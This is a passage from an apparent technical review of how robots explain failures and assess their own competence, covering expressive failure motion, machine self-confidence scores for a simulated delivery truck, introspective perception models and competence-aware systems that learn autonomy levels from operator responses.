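The robot's gripper stays where the task failed, and the software looks for a motion in which the elbow, shoulder and base move as the gripper would have moved. If the cup is too heavy to lift, for example, the gripper stays on the cup and the elbow rises. The software scores each moving part in proportion to *d* cos*ᵏ* *θ*, where *d* is the distance it travels, *θ* is the angle between its direction and the intended one, and *k* sets how much direction matters. With *k* = 1, a movement of 30 centimetres at 45 degrees to the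 intended direction scores 21, slightly more than 20 centimetres in the right direction. With *k* = 3, the scores are 11 and 20. Without the extra weight on direction, the lifting robot exaggerated its motion and twisted its elbow towards its body.

In the main experiment, 120 people watched videos of a robot attempting one of five impossible tasks, such as lifting a cup, pushing an immovable shelf or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the robot act out its attempt three times, and half saw it only repeat the action that had failed. When asked to pick the robot's goal from four options, 95 per cent of the first group chose correctly, compared with 60 per cent of the second. The benefit was greatest for pushing, where it is hard to tell what the robot is trying to do from its hand resting against a shelf.

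People were less sure why the robot had failed. When it acted out an attempt, they ranked the true cause about second on average, up from about third. The motion doesn't show whether the cup is too heavy or the robot is too weak, which an operator would want to know before deciding whether to give the robot a lighter cup.

Participants also rated the expressive robot as more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it. Since both robots failed at the same tasks, the difference reflects how they failed, not what they could do. Kwon and colleagues hoped people would also judge the robot's abilities on other tasks more accurately, but the experiment did not measure this.

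The method also requires the robot to detect that it has failed, and it covers only tasks in which the gripper cannot reach its target. Kwon and colleagues note that it cannot express perception failures. The robot in the riverbed could not have used the method, because its software detected no problem until the robot hit the boulder.

### Recent studies and feedback in shared control

The 2018 and 2019 findings about particular software are mainly of historical interest, since small networks playing Pong or steering a simulated car have little in common with the systems on today's roads. The findings about people may last longer, but few recent studies test them directly. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still used HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in its user study. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people compared two kinds of summary for groups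 of cooperating agents. They rated the new kind slightly higher for completeness but not significantly higher on the other measures. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, and ratings do not show whether anyone could predict a failure.

Simulated tasks also leave out much of what makes a physical robot hard to judge. Pagliarani and colleagues argue for repeated studies with people that include blocked views, delays and rare events, because a single unexplained lunge may affect a person's judgment of the robot more than many normal trials.

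In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* by Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), 25 participants steered a real robot arm with joysticks while software inferred which object they wanted and helped move the arm towards it. The arm's motion was a weighted average of the user's command and the software's. Suppose the software assigns its own command 70 per cent of the weight and heads left for a bottle at 10 centimetres per second, while the user steers right towards a cup at the same speed. The arm then moves left at 4 centimetres per second. Without feedback, the user cannot tell whether the software has inferred the wrong object or the arm is responding badly.

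The participants placed groceries on shelves and sorted recycling from a cluttered table. They did each task with no assistance, with assistance but no feedback, and with four kinds of feedback. The feedback was visual or spoken and gave either the software's best guess at the goal or its confidence in several possible goals.

All four kinds of feedback significantly increased the share of time in which the software had inferred the right goal, and they reduced how often it changed its guess. The inference software was identical throughout, so the improvement came from how people adjusted their steering. Belsare and colleagues found no significant difference between the four kinds on either measure, so knowing the software's current guess was enough.

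More detail did not reliably increase trust. Only the simple visual display raised it significantly, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale, and only in the sorting task. Preferences changed with the amount of clutter. For shelving, 52 per cent of participants preferred the detailed visual display and 24 per cent the simple one, while for sorting the figures were 16 and 48 per cent. One participant said they had not looked at the labels or numbers during sorting.

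This experiment is good evidence that people can correct a misunderstanding when they can see it. It is weaker evidence that they learned the arm's limits, because it measured whether the software had inferred the right goal, not whether users could predict when the arm would fail. From a box drawn around the right bottle, users can see what the arm will reach for, but not whether it can pick the bottle up.

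## Factorized machine self-confidence

Users who can see a robot's goal still need to predict whether it will succeed. The planning software already has much of the information needed for that prediction, because it has a model of the task and can simulate its plan before anyone relies on it. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) uses this information to compute a self-assessment, which is the system's own estimate of how well it will do, or is doing, a task.

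Hutchins and colleagues introduced the term "machine self-confidence" in 2015, but in their scheme experts set the confidence values by hand. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) describes software that calculates the values itself from several factors, each tied to a part of the decision-making process. Israelsen and colleagues set out the full framework in 2025.

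### A delivery truck as a Markov decision process

The main example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts through a network of roads while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A dispatcher who does not know how the planner works has to decide whether to send the truck or cancel the delivery.

The planner represents the delivery as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts:

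- The states are the possible combinations of the truck's position and the gang's.
- The actions are to go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put.
- The transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that the earlier history makes no further difference.
- The reward function assigns a number to each step: −100 while the truck is on its way, −1,000 if the gang catches it and +1,000 when it arrives.

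The return of a delivery is the sum of its rewards. A truck that arrives safely after six steps on the road has a return of 1,000 − 600 = 400. A policy specifies an action for every state, and a solver is the algorithm that looks for the policy with the highest average return, usually giving later rewards less weight.

The planner can therefore fail in several ways. Its model of the roads or the dispatcher's wishes may be wrong, or its solver may find a poor policy. Even the best policy may fail if the gang is waiting on the only road out.

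### The five factors

FaMSeC assigns these problems to separate factors:

| Factor | What it assesses | A change that would lower it for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Whether the plan's likely results meet the evaluator's standard | The dispatcher sets an earlier deadline |
| Solver quality | Whether the solver's approximations are good enough for the task | The solver has time for fewer samples |
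| Model quality | Whether the model matches what the robot observes | The model divides space and time more coarsely |
| Alignment with the user's intent | Whether the MDP expresses what the user wants | The dispatcher's instructions leave the right rewards unclear |
| Past experience | What earlier attempts at the same or similar tasks suggest | The truck did badly on these roads before |

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) wrote in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* that outcome assessment and solver quality were the only factors anyone had fully implemented and validated. They then proposed a measure of model quality. The 2025 paper gives detailed calculations only for outcome assessment and solver quality.

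The last two factors in the table are the furthest from working software. Alignment depends on whether the rewards rank outcomes as the user would and whether the MDP includes everything that matters to the user. Existing methods could help measure the first, but Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can determine the second. Past experience would let the truck learn from other deliveries and other trucks. For example, high fuel prices might lead the gang to stop chasing and wait in ambush. The truck's own model would not include this change, but another company's records might show it.

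### Outcome assessment

Outcome assessment compares a plan's likely results with a standard that the evaluator sets:

1. The software simulates the policy many times from the starting state, using its own transition model.
2. It records the return of each run, or some other outcome such as the delivery time.
3. It averages how far the runs exceed the standard, counting runs below it as zero. It averages the shortfalls in the same way.
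4. It converts the two averages into a score from −1 to 1.

If *G* is the mean gain and *L* the mean shortfall, then

outcome score = (*G*ᵏ − *L*ᵏ) / (*G*ᵏ + *L*ᵏ),

where *k* sets how steeply the score changes when *G* and *L* are nearly equal. The examples here use *k* = 1.

Suppose ten simulated runs have returns of 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, −1, −3 and −5, and the standard is 0. The gains total 29 and the shortfalls total 9. Averaged over all ten runs, the mean gain is 2.9 and the mean shortfall is 0.9, a ratio of about 3.2. The score is (2.9 − 0.9) / (2.9 + 0.9), or 0.53. If the evaluator raises the standard to 3, the mean gain falls to 1.1, the mean shortfall rises to 2.1 and the score drops to −0.31, even though the robot and its plan have not changed.

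The score is not a probability of success. Seven of the ten runs met the original standard. If nine runs had returned −1 and the tenth had returned 29, only one would have met it, but the score would still have been 0.53.

 

Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. One remedy is the Omega ratio, the probability of exceeding the standard divided by the probability of falling short. It is 2.3 for the first set and 0.11 for the second, but it doesn't measure how large the gains and losses are.

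The researchers chose this score over the planner's average return partly because an average hides the spread of outcomes. The improvement is limited because *G* − *L* equals the average return minus the standard, so the average alone still determines whether the score is positive or negative. The spread affects only how far the score is from zero.

In one test, the researchers simulated 10,000 deliveries on a typical road network with the best possible policy and a standard of zero. With the rewards listed earlier, a truck meets that standard if it arrives within ten steps without the gang catching it. The truck was caught slightly more often than it got through, and the score was negative. Since no better policy existed, the low score reflected the difficulty of the roads and starting positions. In another test, with 1,000 runs on each of three networks, the score was −1 where the truck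 could not escape, higher but negative where it had few escape routes, and positive where it had several.

The score's meaning also depends on the outcome chosen. A truck that evades the gang for a long time is penalized at every step, so a score based on returns mainly measures its ability to arrive quickly. A dispatcher who cares more about the truck's safety would need a separate score for that.

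### Solver quality

A low outcome score can also come from a bad policy. On the easiest of the three networks, Israelsen and colleagues stopped the solver before it had finished. Every simulated return from the resulting policy was below zero, and the outcome score was −1. The forecast was correct for that policy, but a dispatcher who saw only the score might have thought the road network was the cause.

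Solver quality is meant to reveal such cases by comparing the robot's solver with a trusted one that has more time and computing power. The robot cannot run the trusted solver before each delivery, so it uses a surrogate model, a learned stand-in that predicts how well the trusted solver would do:

1. Engineers run the trusted solver on a set of training tasks and simulate the resulting policies.
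2. They train the surrogate to predict the average and spread of the returns from features of the task, such as the number of junctions.
3. On a new task, the robot simulates the policy from its own solver and compares the returns with the surrogate's prediction.

The comparison uses the Hellinger distance *H*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the robot's returns have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, the trusted solver's have μ₂ and σ₂, and both follow normal curves, then

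*H*² = 1 − √[2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)] × exp[−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 4(σ₁² + σ₂²)].

The distance alone does not show which solver is better or whether the difference matters. The software therefore multiplies *H* by √*f*, where *f* is the gap between the two means divided by the range of returns in the training data. It gives the result, *D*, a plus sign if the robot's solver has the higher mean and a minus sign if it has the lower. Finally,

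solver score = 2 / (1 + e^(−5*D*)).

A score of 1 means the two solvers do equally well, a score near 0 means the robot's solver is much worse, and a score near 2 means it is much better. The paper's equations subtract the means in the opposite order, which would give the worse solver the higher score. They also divide *D* by 5, which would keep the score between 0.90 and 1.10 for any *D* between −1 and 1. Both conflict with the paper's explanation, which the version here follows instead.

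Suppose, again with invented figures, that the trusted solver's returns average 500 with a standard deviation of 300, and the robot's average 300 with a standard deviation of 400. The Hellinger distance between the two distributions is 0.24. If returns in the training data ranged over 4,000 points, the solver score is 0.87. If they ranged over only 400, the 200-point gap between the averages matters more and the score is 0.60.

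The researchers tested solvers that used Monte Carlo tree search to look different numbers of moves ahead. On a network of 13 junctions, solvers looking 6 to 10 moves ahead did about as well as the trusted solver, which looked 9 ahead, while those looking 1 to 3 ahead did much worse. On a network of 45 junctions, the trusted solver looked 25 moves ahead, and only those looking 22 or 28 ahead matched it. A dispatcher who had seen a solver do well on the small network could not have known from that record that it would be inadequate on the large one.

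On the large network, a solver that looked only one move ahead scored 0.83, while several that looked further did worse. The researchers suggest that those solvers looked far enough ahead to detect danger but not far enough to find a way past it, so they incurred penalties for waiting.

These comparisons used direct simulations of both solvers. Further tests used a surrogate trained on 341 random road networks, with a trusted solver that looked 8 moves ahead. A solver that looked 3 moves ahead scored slightly higher than the trusted one when the truck went where it steered 25 per cent of the time, and slightly lower when it did so 75 per cent of the time. So the score depends on the task as well as the solver. But the surrogate is another approximation. It predicts normal curves, which fit this task imperfectly because returns tend to cluster around two values, one for capture and one for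 arrival.

### When the model is wrong

Both scores depend on simulations, which depend on the transition model. Suppose the model in the ten-run example assumes dry roads, but rain delays the truck and lowers every real return by 4. The simulated returns do not change, so the outcome score is still 0.53. The real returns would be 4, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −3, −5, −7 and −9. Their mean gain is 0.7 and their mean shortfall is 2.7, which would give a score of −0.59. The truck would meet the standard in four of the ten runs instead of seven.

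Running more simulations would not help, because they would only describe the dry roads more precisely. A Kalman filter's error estimate has the same weakness.

Israelsen and colleagues reply that model quality is a separate factor. Outcome assessment is only as reliable as solver quality, and both are only as reliable as the model, so an operator should discount a high outcome score when the model-quality score is low. This answer is good in principle but requires a working measure of model quality. The researchers propose testing how well the model explains the states recorded on earlier deliveries. The dispatcher most needs the warning before a truck's first delivery on a new network, when the truck has no such records.

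They also concede that the data behind the scores come largely from "the agent's own rendition of the task". Their framework assumes that perception is reliable, a gap that learned predictors of perception failure are meant to fill. Conformal prediction can add statistical guarantees to a forecast of returns, but those guarantees hold only under certain conditions.

An outside check compares forecasts with real results. The Brier score does this by averaging the squared difference between the forecast probability of success and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. If the truck forecasts a 70 per cent chance of success before each of the ten rainy deliveries and succeeds in four, its Brier score is 0.33. A forecast of 40 per cent would have scored 0.24. The check can reveal that a robot is overconfident, but only after it has attempted the deliveries.

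### Reassessment during a task

A robot can also check its model as it works. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir tested this in a simulated delivery task in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) and extended it to a real robot in a 2024 paper. The software measures model quality with a surprise index, the total probability of all events less likely than the one observed. An index near 1 means the observation fits the prediction, and an index near 0 means it was very unexpected.

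For example, suppose the model predicts that the robot will be 10 metres along its path, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the robot is at 10.5 metres, the index is 0.62, and if it is at 8 metres, the index is 0.05. The software calculates an index for each monitored variable and uses the lowest. When the lowest index falls below a chosen threshold, the robot runs its outcome assessment again with the information it has gathered since the start.

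Conlon and colleagues tested the index with 20 runs in each of three conditions, first in simulation and then with a small wheeled robot in a laboratory. The rough ground in simulation was an area that slowed the robot and disturbed its speed, and in the laboratory it was a set of sandbags.

| Condition | Average index in simulation | Average index on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground included in the model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
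| Rough ground missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Blocked path missing from the model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The index clearly separated the three conditions, but the values in the first row are too high. If the model's uncertainty estimates had been correct, a single index would average 0.5, and the lowest of several would average less. The model therefore predicted a wider spread of positions than the robot's actual positions had, which makes the check slow to react to small errors.

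The threshold determines how often the robot reassesses itself. In simulation, one check of the index took about 3 milliseconds and one outcome assessment about 46 seconds. Higher thresholds kept the outcome score closer to the result of constant reassessment but used more computing time. The researchers suggest a high threshold for a Mars rover and a lower one for a food-delivery robot, which should not keep stopping to recalculate.

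The index shows that something has changed but does not identify the cause. A new outcome assessment helps only if the robot can add that cause to its model. In the laboratory, the robot could identify obstacles by their tags and get accurate positions from an external camera system. The robot in the riverbed had neither aid. Its wheel rotation count matched its model's prediction, so the index would have been close to 1 even though the wheels had slipped.

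Conlon and colleagues also ran ten demonstrations with a human supervisor, placing a box in the robot's path each time. The index fell, and the robot reassessed the task and reported "very bad confidence" in finishing within 100 seconds. The supervisor steered the robot around the box and handed back control. The robot then assessed the task again, reported "very good confidence" and reached its goal. The supervisor was the paper's first author, so the demonstrations show that the mechanism works but not that it helps other people. Israelsen and colleagues nevertheless group this work with their studies of human participants.

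### What people did with the reports

The largest user study recruited 255 people online to act as dispatchers for the doughnut truck. Each saw 40 random deliveries and decided only whether to send the truck. Some received outcome assessments, solver-quality reports or both, all translated into words, while a control group received neither. Participants earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if the gang caught the truck and lost a little if they cancelled.

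Israelsen and Ahmed report that showing participants either factor, or both, strongly improved their total scores. The reports had a weaker positive effect on trust and barely changed how long people took to decide. Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small rise in trust as a sign that the reports calibrated people's expectations instead of only reassuring them. The better decisions support this interpretation, because reports that only reassured people would have led them to send the truck on more trips that ended in capture.

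In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 online participants guided a simulated robot across a partly hidden grid. They could switch at any time between driving it themselves and letting it drive itself. Debris knocked the robot off course in automatic mode, and a crater ended the task in either mode. Participants started each task with 5 bonus points and lost 5 for failing, 3 for giving up and 0.1 for each manual move.

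Every participant did some tasks without a report and some with one, such as "good confidence in navigating to the goal". For some participants, the software based the report on 100 simulations of the task. For others, it picked the report at random. The researchers also had some robots follow their policy and others choose a random action about half the time.

Participants failed significantly less often with genuine reports than with none. They also gave up more often with a report, so some of the avoided failures were probably abandoned tasks rather than successes. Giving up can still be the right decision, and under these rules it meant a smaller loss than a likely failure. The paper calls the effect moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its published test result implies about 0.15, which is usually considered small. The test also treats 904 tasks as independent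 although each participant did several, which overstates the certainty of the result.

Genuine reports did not significantly increase trust, but good driving increased it by a large margin. The researchers suggest that the questionnaire may have measured trust in the robot's driving but not in its self-assessment.

The reports had a clearer effect on who drove. The researchers measured this as the robot's moves minus the participant's, divided by the total, so 30 robot moves and 10 manual ones give 0.5. Participants drove more themselves after "bad" or "very bad" reports than after "good" or "very good" ones, and they tended to do so whether or not the report was accurate.

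That tendency makes errors in the model more serious. On the study's scale, the truck's score of 0.53 would appear as "good confidence", although its real prospects in the rain, −0.59, would be "bad". The study may contain a similar error. According to the paper, the simulations used the robot's normal policy, so genuine reports about the robots that drove randomly would have overstated how well those robots drove.

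Random reports are also an imperfect substitute for reports based on a wrong model. They are wrong from the start, sometimes too confident and sometimes not confident enough, so an attentive operator has a chance to notice. A robot with an outdated model may report accurately for weeks and then become overconfident when the weather changes, after its operator has learned to rely on it.

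## Introspective perception and competence-aware robots

The doughnut truck computed its confidence from its own model of the roads, so its confidence could stay high when the model was wrong. A robot can instead learn where it fails from outside evidence, such as a second sensor, a later measurement or a person's response. Introspective perception uses such evidence to predict the errors a robot's perception software will make. Competence-aware systems use people's responses to learn how much help the robot needs in each situation.

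### Classifiers that are unsure when they are wrong

Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues (2016) brought the idea of introspection into robotics in *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*. They called a classifier introspective if its confidence is high when it is right and low when it is wrong. Standard scores count a classifier's mistakes regardless of its confidence, but a robot's next action depends on that confidence.

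Suppose hitting a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as a needless stop (a deliberately low figure). A robot that minimises expected loss will drive on only if the chance of a pedestrian is below 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent. If the classifier's top answer is "no pedestrian" but it still gives a 30 per cent chance that someone is there, the robot stops and a wrong answer does no harm. If it gives a 0.1 per cent chance, the robot drives on.

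Confident mistakes are a particular risk in unfamiliar scenes. Many different boundaries between "pedestrian" and "background" may fit the training images about equally well, and their classifications differ most on images unlike any in the training set. A classifier that uses a single boundary ignores these differences, whereas one that averages over many becomes less certain as their classifications diverge. Grimmett and colleagues compared both kinds on driving-related tasks. The averaging classifiers tended to be more introspective, and better introspection led to better decisions.

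However, Rabiee and Biswas (2023) explain in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* that exact methods of averaging need too much computation for complex perception tasks. Approximate methods run one network several times or run several networks, which multiplies the computing time.

### A second model that predicts the first one's errors

Engineers can instead leave the perception software unchanged and train a second model to predict when that software will fail. The second model uses the same sensor data and needs no information about how the software works. In *Introspective Perception* (2016), Daftry and colleagues tested such a model on a small drone that flew among trees at 1.5 metres per second. With the model, the drone flew significantly farther before a pilot had to prevent a crash.

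That model gave one score for the whole image, which does not tell a planner which part of the scene to avoid. Rabiee and Biswas (2019), in *IVOA*, trained a model that also locates the error and predicts its type. Their wheeled robot detected obstacles with a pair of cameras. For training, they added a Kinect depth sensor and treated its readings as the truth:

1. The software picks points on the ground ahead of the robot.
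2. It checks, once with the cameras and once with the depth sensor, whether there is an obstacle within 10 centimetres of each point.
3. It cuts out the part of the camera image around the point and labels it a correct detection, a correct all-clear, a false alarm or a missed obstacle.
4. A neural network learns to predict the label from that part of the image alone.

Nobody has to label images by hand, and the finished network can run on cheaper robots that have no depth sensor. The researchers collected about 6 million image patches over more than 1.4 kilometres of indoor and outdoor driving. On separate drives over the same types of terrain, the network predicted the right label about 90 per cent of the time, averaged over the four labels. It also estimated its own uncertainty, and when the researchers discarded the least certain 30 per cent of predictions, its accuracy rose above 96 per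 cent. The most common causes of error were dark edges at the bottom of walls and reflections or glare. On one shiny tiled floor, the obstacle detector mistook a reflection for a hole.

Even if the network is 96 per cent accurate, most of its warnings could be false. Suppose the obstacle detector is wrong about 200 of 10,000 patches. The network would catch 192 of these errors, but if it also flagged 4 per cent of the other 9,800 patches, it would give 392 false warnings. About two-thirds of all warnings would then be false. This can be acceptable for a planner if a detour adds little time, but an operator who had to respond to every warning would probably begin to ignore them.

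### Learning from later measurements

In 2023, Rabiee and Biswas generalised the method to use any redundancy in the robot's data, including consistency over time, so a robot does not always need a better sensor to find its mistakes. Suppose the software estimates that a lamp post is 8 metres ahead, and the robot drives 3 metres straight towards it. The next estimate should be 5 metres. If it is 7, at least one measurement was wrong, and the software can use the earlier image as a training example of a probable error. The check misses errors that stay consistent, and it does not by itself identify which measurement was wrong.

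They applied the method to visual localisation, in which software tracks points in camera images to estimate the robot's position. The usual error formula assumes the software has matched each point correctly between images, so it underestimates the error when a reflection or a repeated pattern causes a false match. A learned error estimate can correct this. In the earlier Kalman filter example, a wild lidar reading pulled the estimate from 10.0 to 13.2 metres. If a second model had estimated that reading's typical error at 4 metres, the same filter would have given 10.01 metres.

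Rabiee and Biswas report that their method predicted errors accurately on data from real robots and significantly reduced errors in state estimation. The method learns from the robot's working environment, so its predictions can improve during use without human labelling.

### Choosing a level of autonomy

A competence-aware system learns from people instead. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, introduced the model, and Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, extended it. For each situation, the robot chooses an action and one of several levels of autonomy. The 2022 paper used these costs in a simulation of a car that plans routes through a town:

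| Level | The operator's part | Cost to the operator | Added cost of a negative response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Does the task | 10 | None |
| Verified autonomy | Approves or refuses each action beforehand | 2 | 3 for a refusal |
| Supervised autonomy | Watches and can take over | 1 | 10 for an override |
| Unsupervised autonomy | None | 0 | None |

The planner is a Markov decision process, like the truck's, but each state also records the last level of autonomy. The total cost combines the cost of the task, the cost of operating at a given level (such as time spent waiting for an answer) and the cost to the operator. The best level for action *a* in situation *s* is

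χ(*s*, *a*) = the level *l* that minimises *q*\*(*s*, (*a*, *l*); λ).

Here *q*\* is the expected total cost if the robot performs *a* at level *l* and chooses as well as it can afterwards, and λ gives the probabilities of the operator's responses. The robot starts without these probabilities and estimates them from approvals, refusals, overrides and the absence of overrides. Basich and colleagues call χ the system's "competence", but it describes how the robot and operator can work together at the lowest expected cost, which differs from the robot's ability to do the task.

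An autonomy profile lists the levels the robot may use in each situation. Designers can permanently exclude some levels for legal or technical reasons and exclude others only until the robot has gained experience. The robot must get the operator's permission to try a new level, and that level must be next to one it may already use. If the starting profile contains only levels the operator would allow, the robot will never act at a level the operator would forbid.

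Basich and colleagues prove that the robot will eventually settle on the least-cost level in every situation, under these conditions:

- The operator's responses to each situation follow fixed probabilities.
- The robot keeps encountering every combination of situation and action.
- The operator would permit the least-cost level and every level on the way to it.
- The robot stops exploring once further responses are no longer likely to change its choice.

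The second condition matters in practice. In the 2020 paper, a simulated delivery robot crossed roads and opened doors on a university campus. On its first run, it requested approval for 45.8 per cent of its actions. After 150 runs of the same delivery, it did 87.5 per cent of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to the operator. By then it had reached the least-cost level in almost all the situations it could still encounter on that route, but in only about 90 per cent of all situations on the campus. With random deliveries, that campus-wide figure came close to 100 per cent after about 450 runs. The robot needed about 275 responses to learn the single route and about 375 to learn the campus.

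### A door and nine approvals in ten

Suppose a robot has asked to open a door ten times, and its operator has approved nine attempts. With the costs in the table, and assuming that the operator opens the door after a refusal and would override as often as refuse, the expected costs are:

- No autonomy: 10.
- Verified autonomy: 2 + 0.1 × (3 + 10) = 3.3.
- Supervised autonomy: 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.
- Unsupervised autonomy: 0.

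The robot therefore has a reason to move from asking for approval to working under supervision, and then to request permission to work unsupervised. In the route-planning simulation, the operator gave that permission when the estimated chance of an override was below 15 per cent. In a riskier simulation, where a car used the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle, the limit was 5 per cent. At an override rate of one in ten, the robot would work unsupervised under the first limit but supervised under the second. Ten responses are too few to show whether the true rate is above or below either limit, because one refusal in ten is compatible with rates from below 1 per cent to about 44 per cent.

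The refusal may also have had a good reason. Basich and colleagues describe a robot that can push doors open but cannot pull them, and whose model does not distinguish the two kinds of door. Even a perfectly consistent operator will then seem to respond at random. If one door in ten needs pulling, supervision at all ten costs 20. If the robot could tell the doors apart, it could open nine unsupervised and leave the tenth to the operator, at a cost of 10.

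The 2022 paper adds a method for finding such missing distinctions. The software looks for situations where it cannot confidently predict the operator's response, then tests whether an unused feature, such as the type of handle, would improve the prediction. The search is more sensitive when the designers expect the operator to be more consistent. For example, the software can treat one refusal in ten as a sign of a missing distinction if they assume 95 per cent consistency, but will dismiss it as noise if they assume 80 per cent.

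In the obstacle-passing simulation, this method needed fewer than 50 responses to bring the car to the least-cost level in all or nearly all the situations it visited. Without the method, the car settled on full human control in much of the simulation, even where it could have driven itself.

Simulated operators gave all the responses in the 2022 experiments, so the results do not show how many responses the robot would need from real operators, who may be harder to predict. Basich and colleagues analysed overrides by two safety drivers in a prototype car and found that different features predicted each driver's overrides. Most of the correlations were weak, and the strongest was −0.55.

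### When the operator is wrong

Now suppose the operator refuses permission because of a wrong mental model. A building has 100 doors, ten of them glass and another ten stiff. The robot can open every door except the stiff ones. The operator believes that glass confuses the robot's cameras, so they refuse permission at the glass doors and approve the other 90.

| Type of door | Number | Can the robot open it? | Does the operator approve? | Level the robot learns to use |
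|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | Yes | Yes | Unsupervised |
| Glass | 10 | Yes | No | No autonomy |
| Stiff | 10 | No | Yes | Unsupervised |

The operator approves 90 per cent of attempts, and the robot would succeed at 90 per cent of the doors, so the operator's trust looks well calibrated on average. But the robot learns the wrong error boundary. The operator opens ten doors that the robot could have opened, and the robot gets stuck at ten stiff doors with nobody watching. Adding glass to the robot's model would make this worse, because the robot could then predict every response correctly and nothing would make it cautious at the stiff doors. Without glass in the model, the unexplained refusals might have kept the robot under supervision everywhere.

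The error may persist even after the robot fails at those doors, because the robot uses the operator's responses to update its predictions about the operator but not its model of the doors. Basich and colleagues assume that this model is accurate wherever the operator permits autonomy, and that the operator can prevent actions the robot cannot perform. They acknowledge that the system is "only as competent as the human authority believes it to be".

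A good argument for this design is that operators may know about dangers in the surroundings that the robot's sensors cannot detect, such as black ice, and the robot can respect their refusals without a model of the reason. The argument is much weaker when operators are guessing how the robot's perception works.

Overrides are better evidence than approvals because an operator who overrides has usually seen something go wrong, whereas an approval is a prediction. But the robot treats the absence of an override as acceptance, even when the supervisor is looking at a phone. A system that learned this way in Tempe could have counted many unwatched minutes as evidence that it needed less supervision.

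Basich and colleagues simulated an operator who began with a poor understanding of the car, responding consistently 60 per cent of the time at first and 10 percentage points more often after each route. The car still reached the least-cost level in every reachable situation, about as fast as with an operator who was always at least 90 per cent consistent. It needed about twice as many responses from an operator who stayed at 80 per cent consistency. But these simulated operators made random mistakes, which average out, whereas the belief about glass doors produces the same mistake every time. The convergence proof guarantees only that the robot will learn to predict the operator's actual responses.

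The robot's behaviour may even reinforce the mistake, because an operator who sees it hand over control at every glass door could take this as confirmation that glass is a problem, when the robot does so only because of the earlier refusals. In 2025, Israelsen and colleagues criticised some self-assessment methods for helping a machine adapt without producing a full statement of its competence that people can interpret. The criticism applies here, since a competence-aware robot need not record why it is not allowed to do something. A message such as "handing over because you refused at similar doors" would at least show the operator where the rule came from.

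### Planning routes around likely errors

*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) combines the two approaches. The robot plans routes on a map of places and the connections between them. Each connection has a travel time and a probability of failure, and a failure adds a penalty for recovery.

Suppose a corridor with a mirrored wall takes 60 seconds and a longer route takes 80. If the robot has a 30 per cent chance of getting stuck in the corridor, and recovery takes 120 seconds, the corridor's expected time is 60 + 0.3 × 120 = 96 seconds, so the robot takes the longer route. At a 10 per cent chance, the expected time falls to 72 seconds, so the robot takes the corridor.

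The probabilities come from camera images as well as past failures. An introspection model first picks out the parts of an image where the depth estimate is probably wrong. Two more networks then predict whether those errors will cause the robot to fail, since a wrong depth on the ceiling, for example, may not matter. One network uses all the suspect parts together and the other uses each part separately, and the software issues a warning only if both predict the same type of failure. The training examples of failed navigation come from operators' interventions, but the examples of wrong depth come from a depth camera, so an operator's false belief about the cameras would not affect the introspection model.

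The researchers compared this planner with one that learned only from the robot's past failures at each place:

| Test | Tasks | Completed with introspection | Completed using past failures only | Failures avoided with introspection | Failures avoided using past failures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, indoor maze | 11 | 11 | 8 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Real robot, floor of a building | 20 | 20 | 16 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
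| Simulated town | 100 | 97 | 83 | 75 of 78 | 61 of 78 |

The second planner has to fail somewhere before it can avoid that place, which explains much of the difference. In the simulation, it failed 17 times and the introspective planner failed three times. The real-robot tests are encouraging but small. Twenty successes in a row are weak evidence here, as they were for the gravel crossings, and the tasks repeatedly used the same building.

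*Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) uses similar predictions to steer over short distances. One version of its planner checks for nearby parts of the camera image where perception is likely to be unreliable and rejects paths accordingly. If no safe path remains, the vehicle backs up slightly and turns away. An operator who sees this has the same problem as Perseverance's planners after a refusal, because the ground ahead may be passable.

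### Failures missing from the training data

A model trained on past errors may not recognise new kinds of error. Rabiee and colleagues' system correctly predicted just over 70 per cent of both serious and minor failures in a simulated town it had not seen before. Most of its mistakes involved causes that looked very different from the training examples. The introspection stage still helped the system cope with new places. A single network trained on whole images did about as well in the familiar town but much worse in the new one, probably because it had learned details of the first town instead of the visual causes of depth errors.

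The sensor that supplies the labels can also leave gaps in the training data. Strong sunlight interferes with the Kinect, so Rabiee and Biswas could use it outdoors only when there was little sun. Their data therefore probably contained few examples of glare and hard shadows, which are likely to cause trouble for cameras. They could have avoided this with a 3D lidar, which they describe as the ideal sensor, but they chose the Kinect because it was cheaper.

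Software can also check whether an image is unlike the training data, as the bicycle robot's did. This can flag a new kind of obstacle that the introspection model was not trained on. Rabiee and Biswas point out that it cannot detect errors caused by noise or missing information in familiar scenes, such as the uncertain depth of an area in shadow. The two methods therefore detect different failures, and a robot could use both, though neither would reveal that a familiar-looking door is too stiff to open.

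## Robots that predict failure or ask for help

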